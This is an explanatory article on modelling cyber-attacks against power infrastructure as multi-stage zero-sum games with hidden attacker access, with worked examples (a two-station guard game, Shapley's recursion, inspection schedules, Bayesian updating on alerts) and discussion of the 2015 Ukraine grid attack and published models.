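# Cyber-attacks on infrastructure as multi-stage zero-sum games with hidden access levels

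## The attacker, the defender and a one-move game

A game-theoretic model of a cyber-attack is a mathematical description of a contest between a defender, who runs a system such as a power grid or water network, and an attacker, who wants to disrupt it. Each has a list of possible actions, and the damage depends on what both choose. In one family of these models, the attacker moves in stages, gains exactly what the defender loses, and is the only one who knows its access level, which is how much of the system it already controls. The attacker might control an office computer, the control network or the circuit breakers themselves. Such games are hard to solve, but they rest on a few ideas that already appear in a game where each side moves once.

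On 23 December 2015 intruders with remote access to three regional electricity companies in Ukraine opened circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. The US government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), places the attacks on the three companies within 30 minutes of each other, and a 2021 update attributes them to Russian state actors. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University described the outage as the first publicly acknowledged one to result from a cyber-attack. The fullest public reconstruction is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. It rates the outage's effect on the national system as low, since power was out for only several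 hours and for a small share of consumers. The intruders, though, appear to have got in more than six months earlier, and they varied their tactics to suit each company's defences. The analysts thought it very unlikely that the attack was opportunistic, but why the intruders picked these three companies was still debated.

### Why a game and not a failure rate

Engineers have good methods for analysing outages caused by storms and worn-out parts. They estimate how likely each component is to fail, look for the combinations of failures that would bring the system down, and judge the system robust if no single failure would do so or if the dangerous combinations are unlikely enough. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, argue that a system that passes this test may still not survive an intelligent attack. An attacker who has studied the network can make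 two distant lines fail in the same minute, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

A more serious problem is that attackers adapt to the defence. In *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009) explain that planners who add a protective measure to their model and rerun it with the same postulated threat will generally overestimate how much the measure helps. If the United States had publicly installed anthrax sterilisers in every post office, future attackers might simply have used a private courier. Bier and colleagues add that an estimate of the threat can be self-defeating. A planner who rates a site as a likely target may spend enough on it to ensure that nobody attacks it, and a site with a low rating then becomes the attractive target. In that case there may be no fixed probability of attack to estimate. The attacker's choice depends on the defence,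 and the defence depends on what the defender expects the attacker to do, so a model has to work out both together.

The engineers' work is still needed. Reliability analysis provides the numbers a game requires for how much damage each attack would do and how likely it is to succeed.

### North and South

Take a small utility with two stations. North supplies 100 megawatts (MW) and South supplies 60 MW. The utility can guard one of them. The attacker can strike one of them. A strike on a guarded station costs nothing, and a strike on an unguarded station costs everything it supplies. The attacker knows all this and thinks hard about where the guard is likely to be, but it does not see the guard's position before it strikes, and the defender does not see the target in advance either. The loss in MW is then:

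| | Attacker strikes North | Attacker strikes South |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guards North** | 0 | 60 |
| **Defender guards South** | 100 | 0 |

The players are the defender and the attacker, and their moves are choices such as guarding North or striking South. A payoff is what a player gets from a pair of moves. The attacker's payoffs are the numbers in the table, and the defender's are the same numbers with a minus sign. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. It is also non-cooperative, which means the players cannot make binding agreements, so the utility cannot pay the attacker to leave South alone and then enforce the deal. The term goes back to Nash (1951), who assumed in *Non-Cooperative Games* that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. Published one-move grid models, such as the one in *A Game-Theoretical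 Model for Security Risk Management of Interdependent ICT and Electrical Infrastructures* (Ismail, Leneutre and colleagues, 2015), have far more targets and more complicated payoffs.

Game theorists also assume that the players are rational, in a narrow sense. A rational attacker chooses the action with the largest expected loss, given what it believes about the defence. (The expected loss is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.) Its aims need not be sane or decent, and it need not know where the guard is tonight. A more demanding assumption is that both players know the payoff table, know that the other knows it, and can follow each other's reasoning to the end. Bier and colleagues complain that some models ascribe unrealistic "hyper-rationality" to both sides, and that shared knowledge of the payoffs may not hold in practice.

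Brown and colleagues defend a strong assumption of this sort as prudent. If the real attacker knows less about the system than the model attacker, or carries out the attack badly, the defender suffers no more than the model predicts. That seems right to me when the attackers differ only in competence, but the argument doesn't cover an attacker who wants something other than lost megawatts.

### Solving the game

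Suppose first that the defender guards one station with certainty. If it guards North, the attacker strikes South and the loss is 60 MW. If it guards South, the attacker strikes North and the loss is 100 MW. Guarding North is therefore the better fixed choice.

A planner who assumes that the attacker will always go for the bigger station would miss this, because guarding North would seem to cut the loss from 100 MW to nothing. A common security formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, can also mislead. Bier and colleagues warn that it may substantially understate the risk when it is calculated from averages and its terms are correlated. With the guard fixed at North, the average station has a one-in-two chance of being the target, a one-in-two chance of being open to attack, and 80 MW to lose. The product is 20 MW per station, or 40 MW in all. The actual loss would be 60 MW,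 because the attacker would choose the unguarded station.

The defender can do better by choosing at random. A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among moves with fixed probabilities, while a pure strategy is a single move played for certain. Let *g* be the probability that the defender guards North. A strike on North succeeds only when the guard is at South, and a strike on South only when the guard is at North, so the expected losses are:

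- strike on North: 100 × (1 − *g*)
- strike on South: 60 × *g*

The attacker will choose whichever is larger. Raising *g* makes North a worse target and South a better one, so the larger of the two figures is at its smallest where they are equal:

100 × (1 − *g*) = 60 × *g*, which gives 100 = 160 × *g*, and so *g* = 5/8.

At that point either strike has an expected loss of 37.5 MW. Moving away from 5/8 in either direction gives the attacker something to exploit:

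| Probability of guarding North | Expected loss if North is the target | Expected loss if South is the target | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 5/8 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 3/4 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Let *s* be the probability that the attacker strikes North. The expected loss is 60 × (1 − *s*) if the defender guards North and 100 × *s* if the defender guards South. The defender will choose the smaller loss, so the attacker wants to make the smaller one as large as possible, which again happens when the two are equal. Then 60 = 160 × *s*, so *s* = 3/8, and the expected loss is also 37.5 MW.

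So the attacker strikes the less valuable station more often, five times in eight. If the attacker struck North half the time instead, the defender could always guard North and hold the expected loss to 30 MW. Williams (1954) works through a game with the same structure in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a RAND primer on game theory. One installation is three times as valuable as the other, and the defender guards the more valuable one with odds of 3 to 1, while the attacker strikes the less valuable one with the same odds. In general, if the stations are worth *a* and *b*, the defender guards the first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), the attacker strikes it with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), and the expected loss is *ab*/(*a* + *b*).

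To carry out the plan, the utility could roll an eight-sided die each evening and guard North on a five or lower. It has to keep the result secret but not the odds, as Williams stresses, because an attacker who knows that the odds are 5 to 3 still cannot find a target worth more than 37.5 MW on average. In Brown and colleagues' model of a city posting security teams at subway stations, the attacker sees which stations have a team and picks among the rest. Against an attacker who likewise sees which site is guarded, the utility's best choice is to guard North and lose 60 MW, so keeping the roll secret reduces its average loss by 22.5 MW.

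The loss of 37.5 MW is an average and never occurs in a single play of the game. When both players use their best odds, the loss is zero with probability 30/64, 60 MW with probability 25/64 and 100 MW with probability 9/64. A manager might reasonably object that a certain loss of 60 MW is easier to live with than a one-in-seven chance of losing North. Williams considers this kind of objection and answers that the numbers in the table are then wrong. If losing North would ruin the utility, its entry should be higher than 100. That is a fair answer, but Williams admits that once the payoffs measure how much each side minds an outcome, the attacker's gain is unlikely to equal the defender's loss, and the game is probably no longer zero-sum.

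### The minimax theorem

Without randomising, the defender can limit the loss to 60 MW by guarding North, but the attacker cannot guarantee any loss, since a defender who foresaw its target would guard it. Between 0 and 60 MW, each player's result depends on outguessing the other. Mixed strategies remove this gap. The defender can guarantee an expected loss of at most 37.5 MW by guarding North with odds of 5 to 3, and the attacker can guarantee at least 37.5 MW by attacking North with odds of 3 to 5.

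In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), von Neumann (1928) proved that the gap closes in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. Write *x* for a mixed strategy of the defender, *y* for a mixed strategy of the attacker, and *L*(*x*, *y*) for the expected loss. The minimax theorem is then:

min over *x* of max over *y* of *L*(*x*, *y*) = max over *y* of min over *x* of *L*(*x*, *y*)

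On the left side, the defender commits to its odds first and the attacker replies knowing them. On the right side, the order is reversed. With pure strategies, the player who replies has an advantage, so the left side is 60 and the right side is 0. With mixed strategies, the advantage disappears and both sides are 37.5. This common number is the value of the game, the expected loss when both players play optimally. The defender's 5-to-3 mixture is its maximin defence, the defence with the best guaranteed result, which here means the smallest worst-case expected loss.

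Looking for a Nash equilibrium leads to the same pair of strategies. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. If the defender guards North with probability 5/8, the attacker expects 37.5 MW from either target, so any strategy is a best response, including striking North with probability 3/8. If the attacker strikes North with probability 3/8, the defender does equally well guarding either target, so guarding North with probability 5/8 is a best response. Neither player can gain by changing its odds alone, so the pair is an equilibrium.

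No other pair of probabilities is an equilibrium. If the defender guards North more than 5/8 of the time, the attacker's only best response is to strike South every time. The defender then wants to guard South, the attacker switches to North, and the cycle repeats. This also explains why the players should use the exact probabilities even though they are indifferent at the equilibrium. The defender gains nothing directly by choosing 5/8, but any other probability leaves the attacker a better target.

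Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves, zero-sum or not, has at least one equilibrium. He added that in two-player zero-sum games the equilibria are exactly the pairs of "good" strategies in the older theory, which guarantee each side the value of the game. A defender who plays safe in such a game is therefore also playing an equilibrium strategy.

### Stages and hidden access

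This game leaves out two things that were present in Ukraine. The first is time. E-ISAC and SANS describe intruders who gained a foothold in the office networks, collected passwords, found their way to the control networks and learned to operate three different control systems before they opened any breakers. The companies might have detected them and removed them at any of those steps. Even the final strike can have stages. Cremers, Semertzis and colleagues argue in *Game-Theoretical Modeling of Sequential Topology Attacks in Radially Operated Distribution Networks* that an attacker may prefer to disconnect power lines in waves, to watch the operator's response before the next wave and perhaps provoke a response that turns out badly later. The table for North and South has one row for each guard and one column for each strike, so it cannot represent a second decision that depends on what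 happened after the first.

The one-move game also leaves out the attacker's hidden access. In the game, the attacker can strike either station and the defender knows it. But an intruder who has reached only an office computer can strike neither, and one who controls only the breakers at South can strike only there. A defender who knew that the intruder's access was limited to South would guard South and lose nothing. The Ukrainian companies were poorly placed to know how much access an intruder had. Going by press reports, E-ISAC and SANS found no sign that the companies could continually monitor their control networks for intruders. A defender in that position has to choose which station to guard without knowing which ones the attacker can strike.

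## How an intrusion is divided into stages

The simplest approach is to add the stages first and hidden access later. For now, we assume that the utility always knows how far the intruder has got, and that both sides remember everything that has happened so far. Each side still chooses its next move without seeing the other's choice, as in the one-move game.

A mathematical model of an intrusion must specify the states the system can be in, the moves open to each side, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the losses, and a rule for when the game ends. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced games of this kind, which many authors now call Markov games. In the order of play set out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019), both players learn the current state at each stage, choose their actions at the same time, and then see each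 other's choice. The two actions determine the loss for that stage and the probabilities for the next state.

### States and moves

A state should contain everything about the present that affects the rest of the game. In models of cyber-attacks, it usually consists of the attacker's access level on each machine, the condition of the physical system, or both.

Lye and Wing (2002), in *Game Strategies in Network Security*, gave an early example based on access. Their small network has a web server, a file server and a workstation. For each machine, the state records which programs are running, whether the attacker has compromised a user account, and whether any data has been stolen or corrupted. It also records the level of traffic on each of four network links. That makes 252 possible conditions for each machine and 256 traffic patterns, or about 4 billion states. Lye and Wing picked 18 of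 them by hand because they lay on one of three attack scenarios or on the way back to normal operation.

Other models include the physical system in the state. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Grid Protection Against Coordinated Multistage Transmission Line Attacks* (2020), the state is the list of transmission lines still in service. The defender first decides which lines to protect. The attackers then disable several lines at once, the operator adjusts the system until it is steady again, and the attackers choose their next set of targets after seeing which lines are still running. Some models use very few states. One of the games in *CSLE* (2026), a software platform for automated network defence, has three: no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over.

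Two situations can share a state only if the game would continue in the same way from both. This is easy to get wrong when time is limited. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) considers an intruder that can take a limited number of steps before the defender comes back. The intruder's prospects depend on both its position in the network and the number of steps it has already taken, so each state includes both.

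For the utility with stations at North and South, three states are enough: the attacker is in the office network, the attacker is in the control network, or the game is over. In the control network, the players play the one-move game over North and South. In the office network, the attacker can take the main route, which always works if nobody is watching it, or the back route, which works half the time. The defender has enough staff to watch only one route.

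The available actions can change from state to state. In Lye and Wing's game, the administrator can restore the website only in the state where it has been defaced. In some states a player has only one or two sensible actions, so Lye and Wing added "do nothing" entries to give each player three actions in every state.

### Transitions, losses and endings

If the intruder takes the watched route, the utility catches it and removes it for good. An attempt on the back route that fails also gives the intruder away, with the same result. The transitions out of the office network are then:

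| | Attacker takes the main route | Attacker takes the back route |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender watches the main route** | Caught | Control network with probability 1/2, otherwise caught |
| **Defender watches the back route** | Control network | Caught |

Every staged model needs probabilities like that 1/2, and they are often guesses. Lye and Wing assigned their transition probabilities "based on intuition" and suggested that case studies, statistics and simulations could supply better ones.

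Losses could build up at every stage, but in this example the only loss comes at the strike, and it is the same number of megawatts as before. Lye and Wing measured losses as the minutes an administrator would need to repair the damage. *Security Assessment of Electricity Distribution Networks under DER Node Compromises* (2016) uses the operator's costs, which include customers' unserved demand, voltages outside their limits and power lost in the lines.

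The example ends when the utility catches the intruder or the intruder strikes. A modeller could instead fix the number of stages in advance or, as Shapley did, give the game some chance of stopping after every move. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, sums a geometric series to show that if every pair of moves ends the game with probability at least *s*, and the loss at each stage is at most *M*, the expected total loss cannot exceed *M*/*s*. Many later models multiply future losses by a discount factor below one. Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that this is equivalent, because a discount of 10% per stage can represent a 10% chance that the game stops there.

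### Game trees and the order of moves

The older way to draw a game with several moves is as a tree. Play starts at the root, each choice or chance event is a fork, and each leaf is a complete history with its payoff. Security engineers use a similar structure called an attack graph, whose nodes are footholds in a system and whose arrows are the steps between them. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) treats the root of the attack graph as the start of the game and a leaf as the attacker's target. Each path from root to target can serve as a strategy for the attacker, so the modeller can list the paths and turn the tree into a table like the one for North and South.

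A tree works well for short games, but it keeps every history separate, even when two histories lead to the same situation. Suppose a failed attempt on the back route went unnoticed, and the intruder could stay in the office network and try again. The stochastic game would still have three states, but a tree covering ten attempts would contain 20 copies of the control-network game, two for each attempt, and a tree with no limit on attempts would be infinite.

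Trees make the order of moves easy to see, and the order matters a great deal. In *Security Assessment of Electricity Distribution Networks*, the moves alternate. The operator chooses which equipment to secure, the attacker sees this and picks its targets, and the operator then responds to the attack. Because every move is visible, neither side needs to randomize. A simultaneous stage calls for mixed strategies, as the one-move game did. Moves count as simultaneous if each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, even if they act at different times, as when the utility assigns its watch in the morning and the intruder moves at night without having seen the assignment.

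### Shapley's recursion

A player in a staged game must weigh the damage it can do now against the position it will be in next. Shapley solved this by giving each state a value, the expected loss from that point on if both sides play optimally, and including the next state's value in the payoff.

Write *V*(*s*) for the value of state *s*, and let *i* and *j* be the moves of the defender and the attacker. *L*(*s*, *i*, *j*) is the immediate loss and *P*(*s′* | *s*, *i*, *j*) is the probability that the next state is *s′*. Then

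*V*(*s*) = val [ *L*(*s*, *i*, *j*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *i*, *j*) × *V*(*s′*) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. The square brackets hold a table with a row for each *i* and a column for each *j*, and "val" means the value of the one-move game that table defines. A finished game has a value of zero.

In the example, the calculation starts at the end. The control network leads to no further states, so its value is that of the original game, 37.5 MW. Going back one stage, the main route is worth 37.5 MW to the attacker if the defender is watching the other one, and the back route is worth half of 37.5, or 18.75 MW. The table for the office network is therefore:

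| | Attacker takes the main route | Attacker takes the back route |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender watches the main route** | 0 | 18.75 |
| **Defender watches the back route** | 37.5 | 0 |

This game has the same form as the previous one, but with different numbers. The two routes are equally good for the attacker when the defender watches the main one with probability 37.5/(37.5 + 18.75) = 2/3. Each route, and therefore a foothold in the office network, is then worth 12.5 MW. Catching the intruder there instead of after it has reached the control network saves 25 MW on average.

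The attacker takes the main route one time in three and the unreliable back route otherwise. It reaches the control network with probability 1/3, so the expected loss is again 12.5 MW, a third of 37.5 MW. The utility's 2-to-1 odds of watching the main route rather than the back route depend only on how reliable the two routes are. If a third station raised the control network's value to 80 MW, the utility should keep the same odds.

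In the same example, the expected loss depends on which side can see the other's choice before moving. If the intruder could see which route the utility was watching, the utility would always watch the main route and the intruder would take the back one, for an expected loss of 18.75 MW. If the intruder could also see which station had the guard, the expected loss would be 60 MW from the control network and 30 MW from the office foothold. If instead the utility could see the intruder's route before assigning its watch, it would lose nothing.

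Now let the intruder try the back route again after a failure, with nobody the wiser. The value of the office network then appears on both sides of the equation, because staying there is one of the possible results. Call it *v*. The entry for the unwatched back route becomes 18.75 + *v*/2, and solving for *v* gives about 15.5 MW. The table below shows how the value approaches this figure as the number of permitted attempts grows:

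| Attempts left | Value of the office network (MW) | Probability of watching the main route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.50 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 15.00 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 15.44 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 15.52 | 0.586 |
| No limit | 15.53 | 0.586 |

Most of the benefit of persistence comes from the second attempt. The defender's odds also change with the number of attempts left, which is typical of games with a fixed length. When the number of attempts is unlimited, the defender can use the same odds whenever it is in the same state. This is called a stationary strategy, and Shapley proved that both players always have an optimal one in his games.

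A state's value can depend on itself without making the definition circular. Kalogiannis shows that applying the recursion once to any two sets of guesses for the state values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most 1 − *s* times its previous size, where *s* is the smallest chance that a move ends the game. Repeating the step drives the difference to zero, so only one set of values can satisfy the equations. In the example, a single move need not end the game, but any two moves in a row end it with probability at least one half, so the same argument applies.

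### Two network games with access as the state

Lye and Wing solved their 18-state game in about 45 minutes on a 600 MHz computer. At normal operation, the game is worth 210.2 minutes of repair work to the attacker. Once the attacker has a foothold on the web server and a hidden program collecting information there, the game is worth 716.3 minutes, but only 148.2 if the administrator has installed a tool to detect that program. The value is highest, at 1,065.5 minutes, in the states where the attacker controls the file server or the workstation.

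These values rank the footholds, which helps an administrator decide what to protect. However, 999 of those 1,065.5 minutes are the reward that Lye and Wing chose for the next move, stealing the data. They picked a very high number to reflect how serious the theft would be. It doesn't represent time spent restoring the data, because nothing in their model can undo the theft. The top of the ranking therefore depends largely on one judgement about what the data is worth.

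In Lye and Wing's game, an attacker that has broken into the web server can deface the website and leave, or stay and try for the data. If it acts, it should deface the site about three times in four, because the administrator might catch it if it stays. The game is not quite zero-sum, since the two sides sometimes value the same event differently. At normal operation, the administrator expects to lose 206.8 minutes, while the attacker expects to gain 210.2. Such a game can have several equilibria with different values, and Lye and Wing reported the only one they found.

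In *A Markov Game Theoritic Approach for Power Grid Security* (2017), Kamdem, Kamhoua and colleagues applied the same idea to a power company and made the game zero-sum. They start with a graph whose nodes are computers. Each arrow is a known vulnerability that would let an intruder move from one computer to another, and several arrows can join the same pair. The game begins once the company has detected the intruder, which makes it more reasonable to assume that the defender knows where the intruder is.

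Kamdem De Teyou and Shetty's slides, *Security Games for Cyber Resilient Bulk Power Systems*, define a state as the intruder's position and the set of vulnerable services still running. At each stage the intruder chooses an arrow to follow, while the defender chooses one vulnerable service to shut down, which removes every arrow that depends on it. If the intruder's arrow is among those removed, the intruder stays where it is. Otherwise it moves on and collects a reward for the computer it reaches: 12.5 points in the outermost layer of the company's network, 25 in the office network, 50 in the buffer zone around the control system, and 100 in the control system itself. Either way it loses between 1 and 9.6 points for its effort, depending on how hard the vulnerability is to exploit.

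Kamdem De Teyou and Shetty simulated attacks on a network of 100 computers. When the defender shut down services at random, 21% of the attacks ended in the control system, compared with 11% when it followed the strategy from the game. The average time to get there hardly changed, at 4.7 and 4.5 steps. They ran only 100 trials, so chance could account for some of the drop from 21% to 11%.

The payoffs are a weaker part of the model. Because the game is zero-sum, any effort the intruder spends counts as a gain for the defender, even though it doesn't directly benefit a power company. Four office computers earn the intruder as many points as one control server (ignoring the discount), and the defender loses no points for shutting down a service that its own staff may need. None of the points measure lost electricity, and Kamdem De Teyou and Shetty list the physical layer as something still to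 add. In the North and South example, the recursion starts from megawatts at the last stage and works back, so the value of an office computer is the outage it could lead to.

### How many steps between inspections

In all these games, each side makes one move per stage. Real defenders work in shifts, though, and an intruder can do a lot overnight. *Cut-The-Rope* (Rass, König and Panaousis, 2019) builds a game around this difference in pace. The attacker picks a path through an attack graph and advances along it, keeping open a way back (the "rope") through the machines it has already passed. At regular intervals, the defender inspects one node and cleans it. If the attacker has passed through that node, the inspection cuts the rope and sends the attacker back to the point just before the node. Inspecting a node the attacker has not reached has no effect.

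The number of steps the attacker takes between two inspections follows a Poisson distribution with a known average. The defender wants to minimise the chance that the attacker reaches the target, rather than the average depth of the intrusion, because an intruder that gets close and goes no further does no damage. Rass and colleagues worked through a graph with ten nodes, eight paths and an average of two steps between inspections. All eight paths pass through one node near the target. If the defender always inspects that node, the attacker's probability of being at the target is only 0.001. When the defender instead had to choose from five other nodes, it had to randomise among four of them and the probability rose to 0.146.

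Some defenders inspect at random times instead. Suppose the attacker takes *a* steps per day on average and the defender makes *d* inspections per day, with both kinds of event occurring at random and independently. The chance that the attacker completes at least *n* steps before the next inspection has a simple formula, which Kouam and Rass derive in a paper mainly about how much the attacker knows of the defence. If the gap between inspections lasts *t* days, the number of steps *N* has a Poisson distribution with mean *at*. Averaging over the possible lengths of the gap, which has the exponential density *d*e^(−*dt*), gives

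P(*N* = *n*) = ∫ [(*at*)ⁿ e^(−*at*) / *n*!] × *d*e^(−*dt*) d*t* = [*d*/(*a* + *d*)] × [*a*/(*a* + *d*)]ⁿ

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Adding up the probabilities for *n*, *n* + 1 and so on leaves

P(*N* ≥ *n*) = [*a*/(*a* + *d*)]ⁿ

If the attacker takes an average of *a* steps per day and the defender makes an average of *d* inspections, the next event is a step with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*), however long either side has already waited. The attacker completes at least *n* steps before an inspection if the next *n* events are all steps, which has probability (*a*/(*a* + *d*))ⁿ. With two steps and one inspection per day, the chance of completing at least three steps is (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

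Random inspections do not help equally against all attacks. The table compares them with inspections at fixed intervals, with an average of two steps between inspections in both cases:

| Steps the attacker needs | Chance with fixed intervals | Chance with random intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Random gaps are often very short, which is bad for an attacker who needs only a step or two, but occasionally one is long enough for a deep intrusion. On these figures, a defender whose critical machines are many steps from the outside would do better with a regular schedule. The figures assume that the attacker works at the same average pace under any schedule, but an attacker who knew the schedule might work at a different pace.

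The formula also connects inspections to Shapley's stopping rule. If every inspection removed the intruder for good, the game would end with probability *d*/(*a* + *d*) before each step. Suppose the utility's office network lies three steps from the outside, and inspections stop once the intruder is inside. With the rates above, an intruder just starting out would be worth 0.30 × 12.5, or about 3.7 MW.

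Models differ on what an inspection does to an intruder. In the original Cut-The-Rope game, the intruder loses only the part of the path beyond the inspected node, while in the version described in *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), the intruder has to start again. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) allows both full and partial setbacks. It also gives each stage of the attack its own distribution for the time it takes to succeed, so a well-protected machine can take longer to get through than a weak one. This is more realistic than a constant rate but requires estimating many more numbers.

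The original Cut-The-Rope game has no final stage for the defender. Only the attacker knows when the game has started and whether it is over. The defender also does not see the attacker's steps between inspections, so it treats every node before the target as an equally likely starting point for the attacker's next advance.

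## How the attacker's hidden access enters the game

A utility often knows more about an intruder's possible location than the defender in Cut-The-Rope does. It may have reason to think that most intruders never get beyond the office network, or it may have just seen an alert that suggests deeper access. A model can include such knowledge by having the defender assign a probability to each access level. The defender's probabilities at the start of the game are its prior, and its probabilities after observing events are its belief.

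Some models fix the attacker's access before play begins. Chance gives the attacker a type, such as "can strike both stations", which it keeps throughout the game. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) uses them to model a slightly different secret, whether a user of the system is an attacker at all. Other models make the access level part of the state, which can change from stage to stage, and the defender sees only indirect signs of it. A type is enough if the attacker arrives with all the access it will ever have, but a model of the Ukrainian intruders needs a hidden state because they spent months working their way in.

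### Turning unknown abilities into an unseen move

A utility that doesn't know which stations the attacker can strike doesn't know which table of losses applies. Game theorists call this incomplete information, as distinct from imperfect information. *HackAttack* (Ferragut, Brady and colleagues, 2016), a paper about a simulated contest for control of computers, defines information as complete if each player knows the others' payoff functions, and perfect if each player observes every action and its outcome without error. The original game of North and South has complete but imperfect information, because the utility knows the payoff table but doesn't see the attacker's choice of target.

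A game with incomplete information is hard to analyse because a player can't work out a best response without knowing the payoffs. Harsanyi solved this by adding a chance move at the start. The move sets the attacker's access level at random, with probabilities that both players know, and only the attacker sees the result. Both players now know the rules and payoffs of the enlarged game, but the defender doesn't see the outcome of the chance move. The game therefore has complete but imperfect information, and the usual methods apply. However, the model has to assume that the attacker knows the defender's prior, which in practice may be little more than a guess.

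On a game tree, an information set is a group of positions that the player about to move cannot tell apart. The player must choose among its moves with the same probabilities at every position in the set. Suppose an attacker with high access can strike either station, North or South, while one with low access can strike only South. If we draw the attacker's choice before the defender's, the utility could be in any of three positions when it posts its guard: a high-access attacker has chosen North, a high-access attacker has chosen South, or a low-access attacker has chosen South. All three belong to one information set, so the utility must use the same probabilities in each. The attacker knows its own access, so its positions after the two outcomes of the chance move belong to separate information sets.

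### One strike with hidden access

Let *p* be the probability that the attacker has high access. An attacker with low access always strikes South, so only an attacker with high access has a decision to make. Averaging over the chance move gives these expected losses in MW:

| | High-access attacker strikes North | High-access attacker strikes South |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guards North** | 60 × (1 − *p*) | 60 |
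| **Defender guards South** | 100 × *p* | 0 |

If 100*p* is less than 60(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is below 0.375, guarding South is better in both columns, so the utility should guard South every time. A high-access attacker then strikes North and always succeeds, but this is rare enough that protecting South is still worthwhile. The expected loss is 100*p*.

If *p* is above 0.375, neither row is better in both columns and the utility has to randomise. Let *g* again be the probability of guarding North. The columns are equal when

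60(1 − *p*)*g* + 100*p*(1 − *g*) = 60*g*

Subtracting 60*g* from both sides leaves 100*p*(1 − *g*) = 60*pg*. The *p* cancels, so *g* = 5/8, as in the original game, and the expected loss is 37.5 MW. The value of the game for any *p* is therefore

*V*(*p*) = min(100*p*, 37.5)

When *p*, the probability of high access, is above 0.375, the utility's odds stay the same because they only have to make the two options of an attacker with high access equally good. The utility's expected loss is the same whether *p* is 40% or 100%. The attacker does change its odds with *p*, striking North with probability 0.375/*p* when it has high access, so the overall probability of a strike on North stays at 0.375.

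High access is worth most to an attacker when the utility thinks it unlikely. If the utility puts the probability of high access below the threshold of 0.375, an attacker with high access can expect 100 MW and one with low access can expect nothing. Above the threshold, both can expect 37.5 MW.

### What an alert changes

Suppose the prior is 0.2. The utility guards South and expects to lose 20 MW. Now give it an alarm system that raises an alert with probability 0.6 if the attacker has high access and 0.1 if it has low access. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the alert by comparing how often each kind of attacker would produce one:

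P(high access | alert) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12/0.20 = 0.6

The belief has passed 0.375, so the best defence changes from always guarding South to guarding North five times in eight. If there is no alert, the belief falls to 0.08/0.80 = 0.1 and the guard stays at South. Alerts occur 20% of the time, so the expected loss with the alarm system is 0.2 × 37.5 + 0.8 × 10 = 15.5 MW. The system reduces the expected loss by 4.5 MW, even though four in ten alerts come from an attacker who cannot attack North.

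The calculation is easier to repeat with odds. The prior odds of high access are 1 to 4. An alert is six times as likely with high access as with low, so it multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4. The absence of an alert multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9. So an alert can raise the belief above the threshold only if the prior is above about 0.09, and the absence of an alert can lower it below the threshold only if the prior is under about 0.57. Outside that range, the utility would use the same odds with or without an alert, and the alarm system would save nothing.

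### Access that grows during play

With a fixed type, the evidence accumulates. If the attacker lies low for several days and the alarm stays silent, the utility can become nearly sure that access is low. That changes if the attacker can improve its position. Suppose an attacker with low access has a 10% chance of gaining high access each night. Each morning, the utility must first raise its belief to allow for what may have happened overnight, and then update it on that day's alert or silence. The figures below assume that the alarm's reports are independent from day to day and that the attacker's failure to strike reveals nothing about its access:

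| Days without an alert | Belief in high access, if access is fixed | Belief in high access, if access can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.090 |

If access can grow, the defender's belief settles at about 0.09, because it rises each night by as much as it falls after a quiet day. It is therefore hardly lower after a quiet month than after a quiet week.

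The 10% describes an attacker, who may try harder on some nights than others and may take the utility's alarm system into account. The utility therefore needs a model of how the attacker chooses, which it wouldn't need if the 10% described a machine wearing out.

### The one-sided game

A one-sided partially observable stochastic game can model the attacker's hidden access. It adds a prior over the starting states, a set of signals, and the probability of each signal in each state to the kind of staged game Shapley studied. The attacker knows the state, the signals and the defender's past moves, while the defender knows only the signals and its own past moves.

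*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar's 2024 doctoral thesis at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, applies this model to a computer network in work done with Rolf Stadler. The game has the three states mentioned earlier for CSLE, the platform Hammar developed: no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over. The attacker therefore has either some access or none. The game starts with no intrusion, and both players know this.

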